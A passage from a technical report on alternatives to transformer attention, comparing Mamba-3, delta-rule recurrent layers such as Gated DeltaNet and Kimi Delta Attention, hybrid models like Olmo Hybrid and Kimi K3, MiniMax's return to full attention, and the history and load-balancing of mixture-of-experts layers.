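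Mamba-3 also lets the state rotate. Mamba-2 can only multiply its state by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't track whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. A state that rotates 180 degrees at each 1 can, because two half-turns return it to where it started. On this parity task, Mamba-3 scores 100 and Mamba-2 scores 0.9, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.

The last change is for generation speed. To produce a token, the chip has to read the whole state from memory, and Mamba does only about 2.5 operations for each byte moved. An H100, a common data-centre chip, could do about 295 in the time it takes to move one byte. A variant called MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) uses some of this idle capacity by doing up to four times the arithmetic on a state of the same size. Each generation step still takes slightly less time than in Mamba-2, but MIMO roughly doubles the layer's training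 time.

The models in the next table each have 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The last column shows results on a test of pulling facts out of documents.

| Model | Perplexity | Average of standard tasks | Fact extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Mamba-3 | 10.35 | 56.4% | 23.4% |
| Mamba-3 with MIMO | 10.24 | 57.6% | 29.3% |

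Mamba-3 does modestly better in the first two columns. The third column shows the same weakness in recall as the xLSTM tests. Adding one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers (without MIMO) raised the fact-extraction score to 65.9%, above the transformer's. Lahoti and colleagues expect linear layers to be used mostly in such hybrids.

An outside test supports the ranking within the Mamba family. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) reports losses of 3.098 for Mamba, 3.079 for Mamba-2 and 3.059 for Mamba-3, using models of about 505 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. That is a small amount of training, and each model was trained only once.

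### How far this is a revival

By this report's definition, state-space models are only partly a revival. Control engineers had never stopped using them, and neural network researchers had never taken them up. Recurrence did come back, but the mathematics that made it competitive came from control theory and other fields. For example, Gu and colleagues' polynomial memory generalises the Legendre Memory Unit, an earlier design that grew out of models of biological nervous systems.

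Another reason to ignore linear recurrences had been that they seemed far too weak for language, since a linear state can only hold fading sums of past inputs. This objection overlooked the nonlinear functions between the layers, which restore most of the missing power. These functions are applied to each token separately, so they don't prevent parallel training. Making the recurrence's parameters depend on the input restored much of the remaining power.

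But the objection was partly right, because state-space models fail at some state-tracking tasks. The previous section showed this, and *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey by control theorists, also points it out. Mamba-3's rotations handle parity and some modular arithmetic, but not the shuffles of five items on which ParaRNN's layers failed.

A forecaster who in 2019 had listed only the field's own discarded methods as possible replacements for attention would have missed state-space models, which came from control theory, so such lists probably undercount the candidates. However, getting from HiPPO to the first Nemotron hybrids in 2025 took about five years and several redesigns. Developers weren't under pressure to replace attention in those years, so a forced switch might go faster, but a method from another field still has to be adapted before it can be used.

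### Equal size, equal data

The largest controlled comparison is *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), in which NVIDIA researchers trained models of 8 billion parameters on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. A hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard language tasks. On the MMLU exam, the hybrid scored lower early in training, matched the transformer after 1.5 trillion tokens and then scored clearly higher. Some of this lead may not come from Mamba. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) lists other differences between the two networks, including their normalisation, word-order encoding and nonlinear function.

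*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences, but at a smaller scale. Their group at the Allen Institute for AI trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on identical data, changing only the layer that mixes tokens. Each model was trained on eight times the usual compute-optimal number of tokens. The scores below are in bits per byte, averaged over mathematics, code and question answering. Bits per byte is a form of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and lower is better.

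| | 60M | 190M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.146 | 0.941 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Mamba-2 with one attention layer in four | 1.130 | 0.921 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

The hybrid leads at every size up to 760 million parameters, then falls behind at 1 billion. This might be an accident of one model size, especially since models in the same column differ somewhat in their exact parameter counts. But the pure Mamba-2 model also slips at 1 billion, and the hybrid's lead had already narrowed from 0.025 at the smallest size to 0.015 at 760 million.

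These results are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's or with the table from Lahoti and colleagues, where pure Mamba-2 is slightly ahead of a transformer at 1.5 billion parameters. Merrill and colleagues may have tuned Mamba-2 less well than its inventors would have, and they chose a different recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, which beat the transformer at every size. A Mamba-2 hybrid probably performs about as well as a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, which would put its compute-equivalent gain in training close to 1. Mamba-3 may do better, but nobody has published a comparison of this kind for it at 8 billion parameters.

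The stronger case for these layers is their speed at generating text. Lahoti and colleagues timed their 1.5-billion-parameter models against Llama-3.2-1B, a small transformer running on well-optimised software. With 512 tokens, the times were about the same. With 16,384 tokens, the transformer took about seven times as long as Mamba-3 to read the prompt and generate text. All of the gain came from generation, since the transformer was faster at reading the prompt.

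### Nemotron and Granite

NVIDIA has made the largest commitment to Mamba layers, in its open Nemotron models. Of the 52 layers in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H (2025), 24 are Mamba-2, 24 are ordinary feed-forward layers and only 4 are attention, according to *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which reused the design. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaced the feed-forward layers with mixture of experts. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the family, gives the usual reasons for the mix: the Mamba-2 layers keep a state of constant size during generation, and the few attention layers provide accurate access to individual tokens.

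Models using this design have since grown much larger. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of which are active for each token. Nemotron 3.5 Super, a smaller successor from October 2026, has 12 billion active parameters but scores higher than Ultra on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, with 51.78%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model of similar size. This advantage can't be credited to Mamba, because Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, with a different recurrent layer.

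IBM's record is less encouraging. Its Granite 4.0 models, released in autumn 2025, had nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, put the memory saving at more than 70% for long inputs and many simultaneous users, but credited most of the improvement in accuracy to better data and training. The next generation returned to a plain transformer. According to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, the new 8-billion-parameter model matches or beats the older hybrid, which had 32 billion parameters with 9 billion active. IBM attributes this to data quality and doesn't say why it dropped Mamba. The comparison is weak evidence about the Mamba layers because so much else changed, but it shows that a company can adopt a revived method and abandon it within a year. iMagazine's *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026) reported that Granite 4.2 followed in August 2026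 in the same three sizes, so it probably keeps the transformer design.

Software may have been part of the problem. Soule and Bergmann say that most programs for serving language models were written for transformers, and that IBM had to work with the programs' developers before Granite 4.0 could run well. IBM also released one small transformer for customers whose systems couldn't handle the hybrids. *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an article in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, says the first wave of interest in Mamba faded partly because of such difficulties and partly because of models that got worse when scaled up. It reports that the tools were still poor in 2026. The Olmo hybrid's developers had to turn off several optimisations to get numerically stable results, and reinforcement learning then took more compute than with the equivalent transformer. The Olmo model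 uses Gated DeltaNet rather than Mamba, but Mamba hybrids depend on much of the same software.

Several groups are working to improve the software for running state-space models. The work on Nemotron 3.5 included new methods for caching the recurrent state, as well as new kernels, the small programs that carry out a layer's arithmetic on the chip. Lahoti and colleagues released kernels for Mamba-3. In October 2026 NVIDIA (2026) published three kernels for Mamba-2 that it had optimised with engineers from Jane Street, a trading firm that uses deep learning in its quantitative research. Demand from outside language modelling helps keep a method usable even when some language-model developers, like IBM, move away from it.

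## The delta rule and hybrid models that mix recurrence with attention

Outside NVIDIA, developers of large hybrid models have mostly chosen recurrent layers built on the delta rule over Mamba. A delta-rule layer can replace one stored item without changing the others, whereas Mamba-2 can only make room for a new item by fading all the old ones.

### From the Widrow–Hoff rule to Kimi Delta Attention

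Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, two engineers at Stanford, published the delta rule in 1960 as a way to train a single artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the results. The rule compares this output with the desired one and corrects the weights in proportion to the error:

w ← w + β·(target − w·x)·x

The number β sets the size of the correction. When the output is right, the error is zero and the weights stop changing. Engineers kept using this rule under the name "least mean squares", and it became a standard method for cancelling echoes on telephone lines.

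A delta-rule layer applies the same correction, while the model reads, to the memory table S of Schmidhuber's 1991 fast weight networks. Linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, only adds the product v·kᵀ to this table for each token, where k is the token's key and v its value, so old values stay in the table after the text has revised them. In 2021 Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with the delta rule, in a layer now known as DeltaNet:

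Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ·(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁·kₜ)·kₜᵀ

The bracket holds the error, meaning the difference between the new value and what the table currently returns for that key. Gated DeltaNet, from December 2024, adds a forgetting factor α like the one in Mamba-2. With the terms rearranged, the update is

Sₜ = αₜ·Sₜ₋₁·(I − βₜ·kₜ·kₜᵀ) + βₜ·vₜ·kₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and multiplying a table by it leaves the table unchanged. The layer computes α and β from the current token, usually as numbers between 0 and 1, and scales each key to length 1. The part with the minus sign erases what the table holds under the key, and the last term writes the new value.

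A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose a table holds the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (7, 4) under the key (0, 1). The text then revises the first fact, pairing the key (1, 0) with the value (5, 2). The table still returns (3, 1) for that key, so the error is (2, 1). With α and β both at 1, the delta rule adds (2, 1) to the first column and leaves the second unchanged.

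| Update | Returned for key (1, 0) | Returned for key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | (3, 1) | (7, 4) |
| Linear attention | (8, 3) | (7, 4) |
| Linear attention with forgetting, α = 0.5 | (6.5, 2.5) | (3.5, 2) |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (5, 2) | (7, 4) |
| Delta rule, β = 0.5 | (4, 1.5) | (7, 4) |

When a key's value is updated, linear attention returns the sum of the old and new values instead of the new one alone. Forgetting reduces this error but also damages unrelated facts. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference between linear attention and the delta rule in terms of optimisation. The delta rule takes one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between S·k and v, so it has a minimum to move towards. Plain linear attention follows the gradient of a measure with no minimum, so its table can grow without limit.

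Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from October 2025, gives each column of the table its own forgetting factor. In the example, factors of 1 and 0.5 would keep the first column and halve the second before the correction. A single β still controls how strongly the layer overwrites. If all the forgetting factors are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, small KDA models were the most accurate at reversing a sequence, recalling stored pairs and tracking 64 stacks of items. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks.

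DeltaNet attracted little use for its first three years because it trained slowly. Each token multiplies the state by a full matrix, and a parallel scan would have to multiply those matrices together, the same expense that led Danieli and colleagues to simplify their layers in ParaRNN. A 2024 algorithm by Songlin Yang and colleagues avoids this by using the special form of the matrices. For two tokens with α = 1,

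(I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ) = I − w₁k₁ᵀ − w₂k₂ᵀ

where w₁ = β₁k₁ and w₂ = β₂(k₂ − β₁(k₁·k₂)k₁). The combined effect of 64 tokens therefore fits into 64 pairs of vectors, and the chip never has to multiply the full matrices by each other. Numerical analysts had worked out this shortcut in the 1980s for other purposes. The chip can then work through the text in chunks, as it does with Mamba-2.

### Why a fixed-size state fails at exact recall

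The two-dimensional table has room for only two keys at right angles. Suppose the layer now stores the value (1, 1) under a third key, (0.6, 0.8). The table already returns (8.6, 4.4) for that key, a mixture of the other two values, so the delta rule subtracts the difference between (8.6, 4.4) and (1, 1). The new key then returns (1, 1), but the key (1, 0) returns (0.44, −0.04) instead of (5, 2).

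No update rule can remove the problem altogether. A state of n bits can take at most 2ⁿ forms, but there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible lists of n + 1 zeros and ones, so at least two lists must leave the layer in the same state. If someone then asks about a position where those lists differ, the layer gives the same answer for both and gets one of them wrong. This argument doesn't apply to full attention, because its memory grows with the text.

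Merrill and colleagues tested recall with short programs that set a list of bits and then look up one of them. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. The transformer was nearly perfect, and the hybrid was perfect. But a state of thousands of numbers can easily hold 128 bits, so the counting argument doesn't explain why the Gated DeltaNet model failed.

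Much of the explanation seems to lie in training. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, first measured how much such layers can hold when trained only on recall. The number of random pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 36 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. At that rate, a 128-by-128 table holds about 455 pairs. This is more than the 128 keys that fit at right angles, because the model only has to pick the right token from the vocabulary and can tolerate some interference. One DeltaNet layer, with a state the same size as that of a layer in their language models, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs spread over 16,000 tokens.

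Ordinary language-model training doesn't produce anything like this. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, changing only the layer that mixes tokens. When a rare token came up again at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token as before, the linear models' loss on it was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than the softmax model's. Only 1.7% of all tokens completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the text, and on the remaining tokens the linear models' loss was between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher. The deficit therefore has little effect on the average loss, so training only weakly pushes a model to correct it.

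During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the model a reason to use long context. They repeated sentences within the training texts and gave extra weight to tokens that long context makes easier to predict. These changes closed the long-distance gap with a normally trained softmax model but made general prediction slightly worse. KDA layers may also start at a disadvantage. According to *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), their forgetting factors are fairly small at first, so early in training the state mostly holds recent tokens.

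This makes recall a smaller obstacle to replacing attention than the published benchmarks suggest, at least for texts of moderate length. But the experiments are small. The state can also hold only a limited amount of information, so a company that wants its model to quote accurately from any part of a million-token codebase can't rely on better training alone.

### One attention layer in four

Hybrid models use attention layers to get around the limit, and only those layers need a cache. If one layer in four uses attention, the cache shrinks by about three quarters. For a million-token text, Zhang and colleagues measured a hybrid model generating up to six times as fast as a full-attention model.

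The choice of one in four comes from experiments, not theory. Zhang and colleagues and Merrill and colleagues each varied the ratio, with KDA and Gated DeltaNet respectively:

| Share of attention layers | Kimi Linear test: validation perplexity | Olmo test, 1B models: bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.77 | 0.682 |
| 1 in 2 | 5.66 | 0.674 |
| 1 in 4 | 5.65 | 0.669 |
| 1 in 8 | 5.70 | 0.675 |
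| 1 in 16 | 5.82 | not tested |
| None | not tested | 0.677 |

Lower is better in both columns. The best ratio is the same in both, but anything from one in two to one in eight comes close. Neither set of experiments reports how much the results would vary between repeated runs. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) uses one in eight for the larger of its two models and one in five for the smaller. Spreading the attention layers evenly works slightly better than grouping them in the middle of the network (0.669 against 0.672 in the Olmo test). The lead over the pure transformer in the Olmo column may partly reflect the models' unequal parameter counts.

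Hybrids may also be able to do things that neither a transformer nor a purely recurrent model can. Merrill and colleagues doubled β in the erasing part of the update, which lets a layer swap two columns of its table. For example, with β = 1 and the key (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ swaps the two entries of any vector. In one of their tests, a program sets a list of bits, swaps five variables many times, and then uses one variable to look up a bit. Recurrent layers are suited to tracking the swaps, and attention is suited to looking up the bit. The hybrid stayed essentially perfect as the programs grew, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model both got worse.

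Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this problem at any length and that a transformer of fixed depth can't, though the transformer result depends on a conjecture in complexity theory. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves limits on transformers in a related setting without such a conjecture. These results may not matter for ordinary text. When Merrill and colleagues removed the doubling, the hybrid fell to 57% on the hardest version of the test but predicted ordinary text about as well as before. The ability to swap columns is therefore probably not the main reason these hybrids train efficiently.

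### What Olmo Hybrid measured

Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same group, is the best public test of a delta-rule hybrid at a realistic amount of training. Merrill and colleagues trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, an earlier model from the same institute trained with nearly the same data and settings.

However, Olmo 3 uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. In the rest, each token attends only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, a method called sliding-window attention. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet and leaves the full-attention layers in place. Because both models have the same share of full attention, the comparison shows what recurrence gains over sliding windows but not what a developer would lose by giving up full attention.

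Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. The two models take about the same computation per token, so these savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 2.0 and 1.5. The loss figure is probably safer to use in a forecast, because a score on a single exam can rise for reasons that don't carry over to other tasks.

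In benchmarks at the end of pretraining, the hybrid led by 3 to 4 points on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but trailed by about 2 points on code and general question answering. After a further stage of training on selected data, it led in all five areas, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. This later lead is harder to attribute to the architecture, because the hybrid's developers had also changed the data selection and doubled the batch size.

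The following scores are from RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. YaRN and DroPE are methods for adapting a model to texts longer than those it first trained on.

| Model and method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

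The 14.1-point gain that Merrill and colleagues advertise at 64,000 tokens compares the first row with the last. When both models use the same method, the gain is 6.0 points. The other 8.1 points came with DroPE, and they didn't report a DroPE result for Olmo 3. The hybrid is also slightly worse than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens, where a sliding window covers nearly the whole text.

### What Merrill and colleagues extrapolated

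The claim that the saving grows with size comes from a different set of experiments. Merrill and colleagues trained models labelled 60 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the loss L of each design to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to be fitted (α and β here have nothing to do with the gates). They then calculated how many tokens each design would need to reach a loss of 2.474. The transformer would need 1.3 times as many as the hybrid at 1 billion parameters, 1.68 times at 7 billion and 1.89 times at 70 billion.

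The fits predict the loss of larger models fairly well. They came within 0.3% of the actual loss for both 7-billion-parameter models and within 1.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But the two 7-billion-parameter models differ in loss by only about 1.4%, so an error of 1.7% is larger than the gap between them. At 10²² FLOPs, the hybrid's projected loss is about 0.04 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

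The target loss of 2.474 is also a problem. It is the lowest loss that any of the small models reached, whereas Olmo 3 7B finished at 2.17. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach 2.474 early in training, so the projected saving of 1.89 applies to a stage that few people care about.

Merrill and colleagues got a firmer result when they forced both designs to share the same exponents, 0.22. The data constant B was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with intervals that don't overlap. If the other constants were equal, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid to reach the same loss at every size. So there is decent evidence that the hybrid learns more from each token, but very little that its advantage grows with size. A forecaster could reasonably use 1.5, the measured gain on loss at 7 billion parameters, and hold it constant for larger models.

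### Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Developers began using these layers before this evidence appeared. Alibaba's Qwen group used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in 2025, less than a year after the layer's publication, and again in Qwen3.5 in 2026. K3 followed in July 2026 with KDA. At least two other developers have since adopted Moonshot's layer, in the AliceAI model described earlier and in GLM-5.3-Flash, which Raschka lists as a hybrid of KDA and compressed attention. K3 came about five years after the first DeltaNet paper, but for most of that time no one could train the layer quickly. Large-scale use began little more than a year after the parallel algorithm appeared.

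According to SemiAnalysis, K3 uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last, for a total of 24 full-attention layers and 69 KDA layers. The attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses keys and values to shrink the cache but still compares each token with all earlier ones. K3 has no separate encoding of word order, because the gradual forgetting in the KDA layers already provides information about how far back a token was. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot also had to put a lower limit on the forgetting factors, because intermediate numbers could otherwise grow too large for the chip's fastest arithmetic.

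Moonshot says K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2, but attributes this to all the changes together, including new connections between layers, sparser expert layers and better data. It has not published a comparison model of the same size, trained on the same data, with full attention in every layer. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how much KDA contributed.

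The closest thing to a matched comparison for K3 is the experiment behind Kimi Linear, its smaller predecessor. Zhang and colleagues trained four models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | RULER, 128,000 tokens | Average of long-context tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention (MLA) | 47.2 | 81.3 | 52.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 47.9 | 80.5 | 51.2 |
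| Kimi Linear with word-order encoding | not reported | 78.8 | 51.8 |
| Kimi Linear | 51.0 | 84.3 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear scores best, but the middle rows make the result look more fragile. On long texts, full attention beat a hybrid with plain Gated DeltaNet. It also beat, on average, a version of Kimi Linear that kept the usual word-order encoding in its attention layers. Kimi Linear's long-context lead therefore depends on combining KDA with attention layers without that encoding. A developer who only swapped in a delta-rule layer might have concluded that it didn't work.

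Other results from the same experiment favour the hybrid more clearly. In a separate series of five smaller model sizes, the hybrid needed less compute than full attention to reach the same loss, even though Zhang and colleagues had tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid. The hybrid also improved faster during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The layer's inventors ran all of these tests, and K3 has about 35 times as many active parameters as the largest models they tested.

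K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 successor, keeps all 69 KDA layers but changes the other 24. Raschka reports that these now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small added component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. All earlier tokens remain available for later selections. The leading open-weight model therefore no longer has any full-attention layers, though it still relies on softmax attention and a cache that grows with the text. Recurrence and sparse selection are now both in large-scale use as partial substitutes for full attention, and K3.1 Pro combines them.

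Switching may not require training a new model from scratch. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converts trained full-attention models, such as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, into hybrids with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. At 128,000 tokens, the converted models need about a quarter as much memory as the originals, and they can still reason and retrieve from long texts. When the same study converted models to sliding windows instead, mathematics and retrieval scores collapsed. Nobody has shown that the method works on models a hundred times larger, but if it does, it would greatly shorten the delay from a forced switch.

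### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, instead moved from a hybrid to full attention. Its 2025 model, M1, mixed linear attention with softmax attention. M1 had 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active (MiniMax, 2025), which made it one of the largest hybrids of its time. Its successor, M2, used full attention in all 62 layers.

Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision in a blog post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that the company's earlier hybrids matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including MMLU and a long-context benchmark, but at larger scale turned out to be clearly worse at reasoning that takes several steps. MiniMax then built a test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun's team couldn't tell whether the test would still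 predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether there were other weaknesses they hadn't found. Experiments big enough to settle these questions take a great deal of compute, which linear attention was meant to save.

Sun's other reasons concern engineering:

- Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors than full attention, and MiniMax had run into serious precision problems during M1's reinforcement learning.
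- Existing code for linear attention spent much of its time moving data, even in training, and left the chips' arithmetic units idle.
- Companies save money by storing the work done on a text's opening and reusing it when another request begins the same way. A cache of separate tokens can be cut at any point, but a recurrent state only covers the exact stretch of text that produced it.
- Many systems let a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check. If the large model rejects a draft, a recurrent layer has to restore an earlier state.

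Sun thought all of these problems could be solved, and Moonshot has since solved at least the one about reuse by writing software that stores and reuses KDA states for Kimi K3. Moonshot reports that over 90% of the input in coding work now comes from stored results, at a tenth of the normal price. IBM's experience with Granite 4.0 was similar to MiniMax's, so immature software seems to be a recurring problem with switching, but a smaller one for later adopters.

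The objection about reasoning is harder to dismiss. Sun published no numbers for it, and M1's linear attention had no delta rule, so the problem may not affect newer layers. MiniMax did publish measurements for a different alternative, sliding-window attention. Raschka explains in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the company compared full attention with a version of M2 that used sliding windows in some layers. Both scored 99 on two retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens, but on a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the sliding-window version scored 72. MiniMax had created that version by retraining a partly trained full-attention model, and Sun suspects that the model's retrieval patterns had already formed and couldn't change.

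Even so, Sun's account weakens some of the evidence for hybrids. The Olmo and Kimi Linear comparisons rely heavily on the kinds of benchmark that, in MiniMax's experience, failed to reveal the deficit. K3's strong results on long programming tasks are somewhat reassuring because those tasks need many steps of reasoning, but without a comparable full-attention model, they can't rule out a hidden loss. The 1.5-fold gain from Olmo Hybrid therefore measures how efficiently a hybrid learns to predict text, and a forecaster should allow for the possibility that it performs worse than full attention on harder tasks.

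MiniMax hasn't stayed with full attention either. In May 2026, about seven months after rejecting linear attention as a substitute, it announced that its next model, M3, would use a new sparse attention mechanism (VentureBeat, *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*). Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* concluded from a company diagram that M3 selects blocks of earlier tokens and applies ordinary softmax attention to them, and that linear attention was unlikely to return.

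## Mixture of experts: from 1991 to today's largest models

Kimi K3's recurrent and attention layers hold only a small share of its weights. The dimensions listed in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* imply that about 2.7 trillion of its 2.8 trillion weights belong to sub-networks called experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token. Developers now use experts to run a very large model with the computation of a much smaller one, but researchers introduced them in 1991 for a different purpose.

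### The 1991 model

When one network learns several subtasks, weight changes that help with one often undo progress on another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, proposed to divide the work among several small networks, the experts. Another network, the gate, looks at each input x and decides how much each expert's answer should count:

y = g₁(x)·E₁(x) + g₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

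Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The gate computes the weights with a softmax, as attention does.

The experts have to compete to specialise. If training corrects only the error of the combined answer, each expert learns to compensate for the others' errors, and many experts contribute to every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead judged each expert's answer separately and gave most of the correction to the expert that did best. An expert's share of the correction is proportional to gᵢ·exp(−eᵢ/2), where gᵢ is its gate weight and eᵢ is its squared error. If two experts have equal gate weights and squared errors of 2 and 8, their shares are 95% and 5%. The correction to the better expert's answer is then about ten times as large, even though that answer was already closer to the target.

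The networks had to tell apart four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two measured frequencies. Mixtures of 4 and 8 experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks with a similar number of weights needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them then got 90% of the test cases right. In a later re-run, *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, the experts again divided the vowels sensibly between them, but the speed advantage didn't reappear.

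This design saves no computation. A softmax weight can be tiny but never exactly zero, so every expert has to process every input, and training needs every expert's error to work out the shares. Running eight experts takes eight times as much computation as running one. In the vowel test, all but two or three experts ended up with weights of practically zero on every case, so most of that computation was wasted.

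### Keeping only the top k experts

For the next two decades, researchers mostly treated a mixture of experts as a complete model and varied the type of expert. Others proposed switching off parts of a network to save computation, but had little success. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, blamed this partly on chips that were much better at arithmetic than at branching. They also blamed the usual image datasets, which had at most 600,000 pictures, too few to make use of an enormous network.

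Their own design uses the same weighted sum but keeps only the k highest gate scores and sets the other weights to exactly zero, so the layer can skip those experts. For example, if k is 2 and the gate gives eight experts the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.4, −1.1 and −2.0, the softmax over the top two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer runs only those two experts. If they output 10 and 4, the layer outputs 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4, or about 8.4.

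The effect on size is easiest to see in a small transformer layer with 4 million weights in its attention part and 8 million in its feed-forward network, the part that handles each token separately. The developer replaces the feed-forward network with eight experts of the same size:

| Layer | Total weights | Active weights per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) | 12 million | 12 million |
| Eight experts, all used | 68 million | 68 million |
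| Eight experts, top two used | 68 million | 20 million |

The gate adds only a few thousand weights. The layer in the last row has 5.7 times as many weights as the dense layer but uses 1.7 times the arithmetic, since the arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of active weights.

In 2017 the leading language models were still recurrent, so Shazeer and colleagues put their expert layer between two LSTM layers. Each token used four experts and about 8 million multiply-adds. With those held fixed, increasing the number of experts to 4,096 cut perplexity by 24%. Of their large models, the one with the least arithmetic per token reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes through the data. The best published LSTM had reached 34.7 after ten passes, with 17 times as much arithmetic per token. It used only about eight times as much chip time (1,888 chip-hours against 240), partly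 because the chips did fewer operations per second on the expert model. Later expert models have also saved less time than arithmetic.

### How routing collapses, and how developers balance it

The competition that made the 1991 experts specialise causes problems when the layer runs only a few experts for each token. An expert that the gate doesn't pick gets no training signal from that token. If one expert is slightly better early on, the gate picks it more often, so it learns faster and gets picked even more. Shazeer and colleagues found that, without intervention, their gates settled on the same few experts for every input. If a model has 4,096 experts but uses only five, the rest take up memory and add almost nothing.

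To fix this, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. They summed each expert's gate weights over a batch, then divided the variance of these totals by the square of their mean. With eight tokens and eight experts, the mean is 1. Totals of 1 for every expert give a penalty of 0, totals of 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 0.5, and totals of 4 for two experts and 0 for the rest give 3. A hand-tuned constant scales the penalty. They also needed a second penalty, based on the number of tokens each expert received, because one expert might receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. Their totals would look balanced, but the chip holding the second expert could run out of memory.

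Such penalties pull the gate away from the choice that predicts the text best. A newer method adds a bias to each expert's score, raising it for underused experts and lowering it for busy ones. The bias affects only which experts the gate picks. Suppose a busy expert scores 0.70 with a bias of −0.10, and an underused one scores 0.62 with a bias of +0.05. The token goes to the underused expert (0.67 against 0.60), but the layer still calculates that expert's weight from 0.62. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts two ways of setting the bias. In DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, the bias changes by a fixed step that the developers have to choose. In K3, it is calculated from quantiles of the scores, which are the levels that given shares of the tokens exceed. According to Kimi, this removes a sensitive setting.

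### Why adoption lagged after 2017

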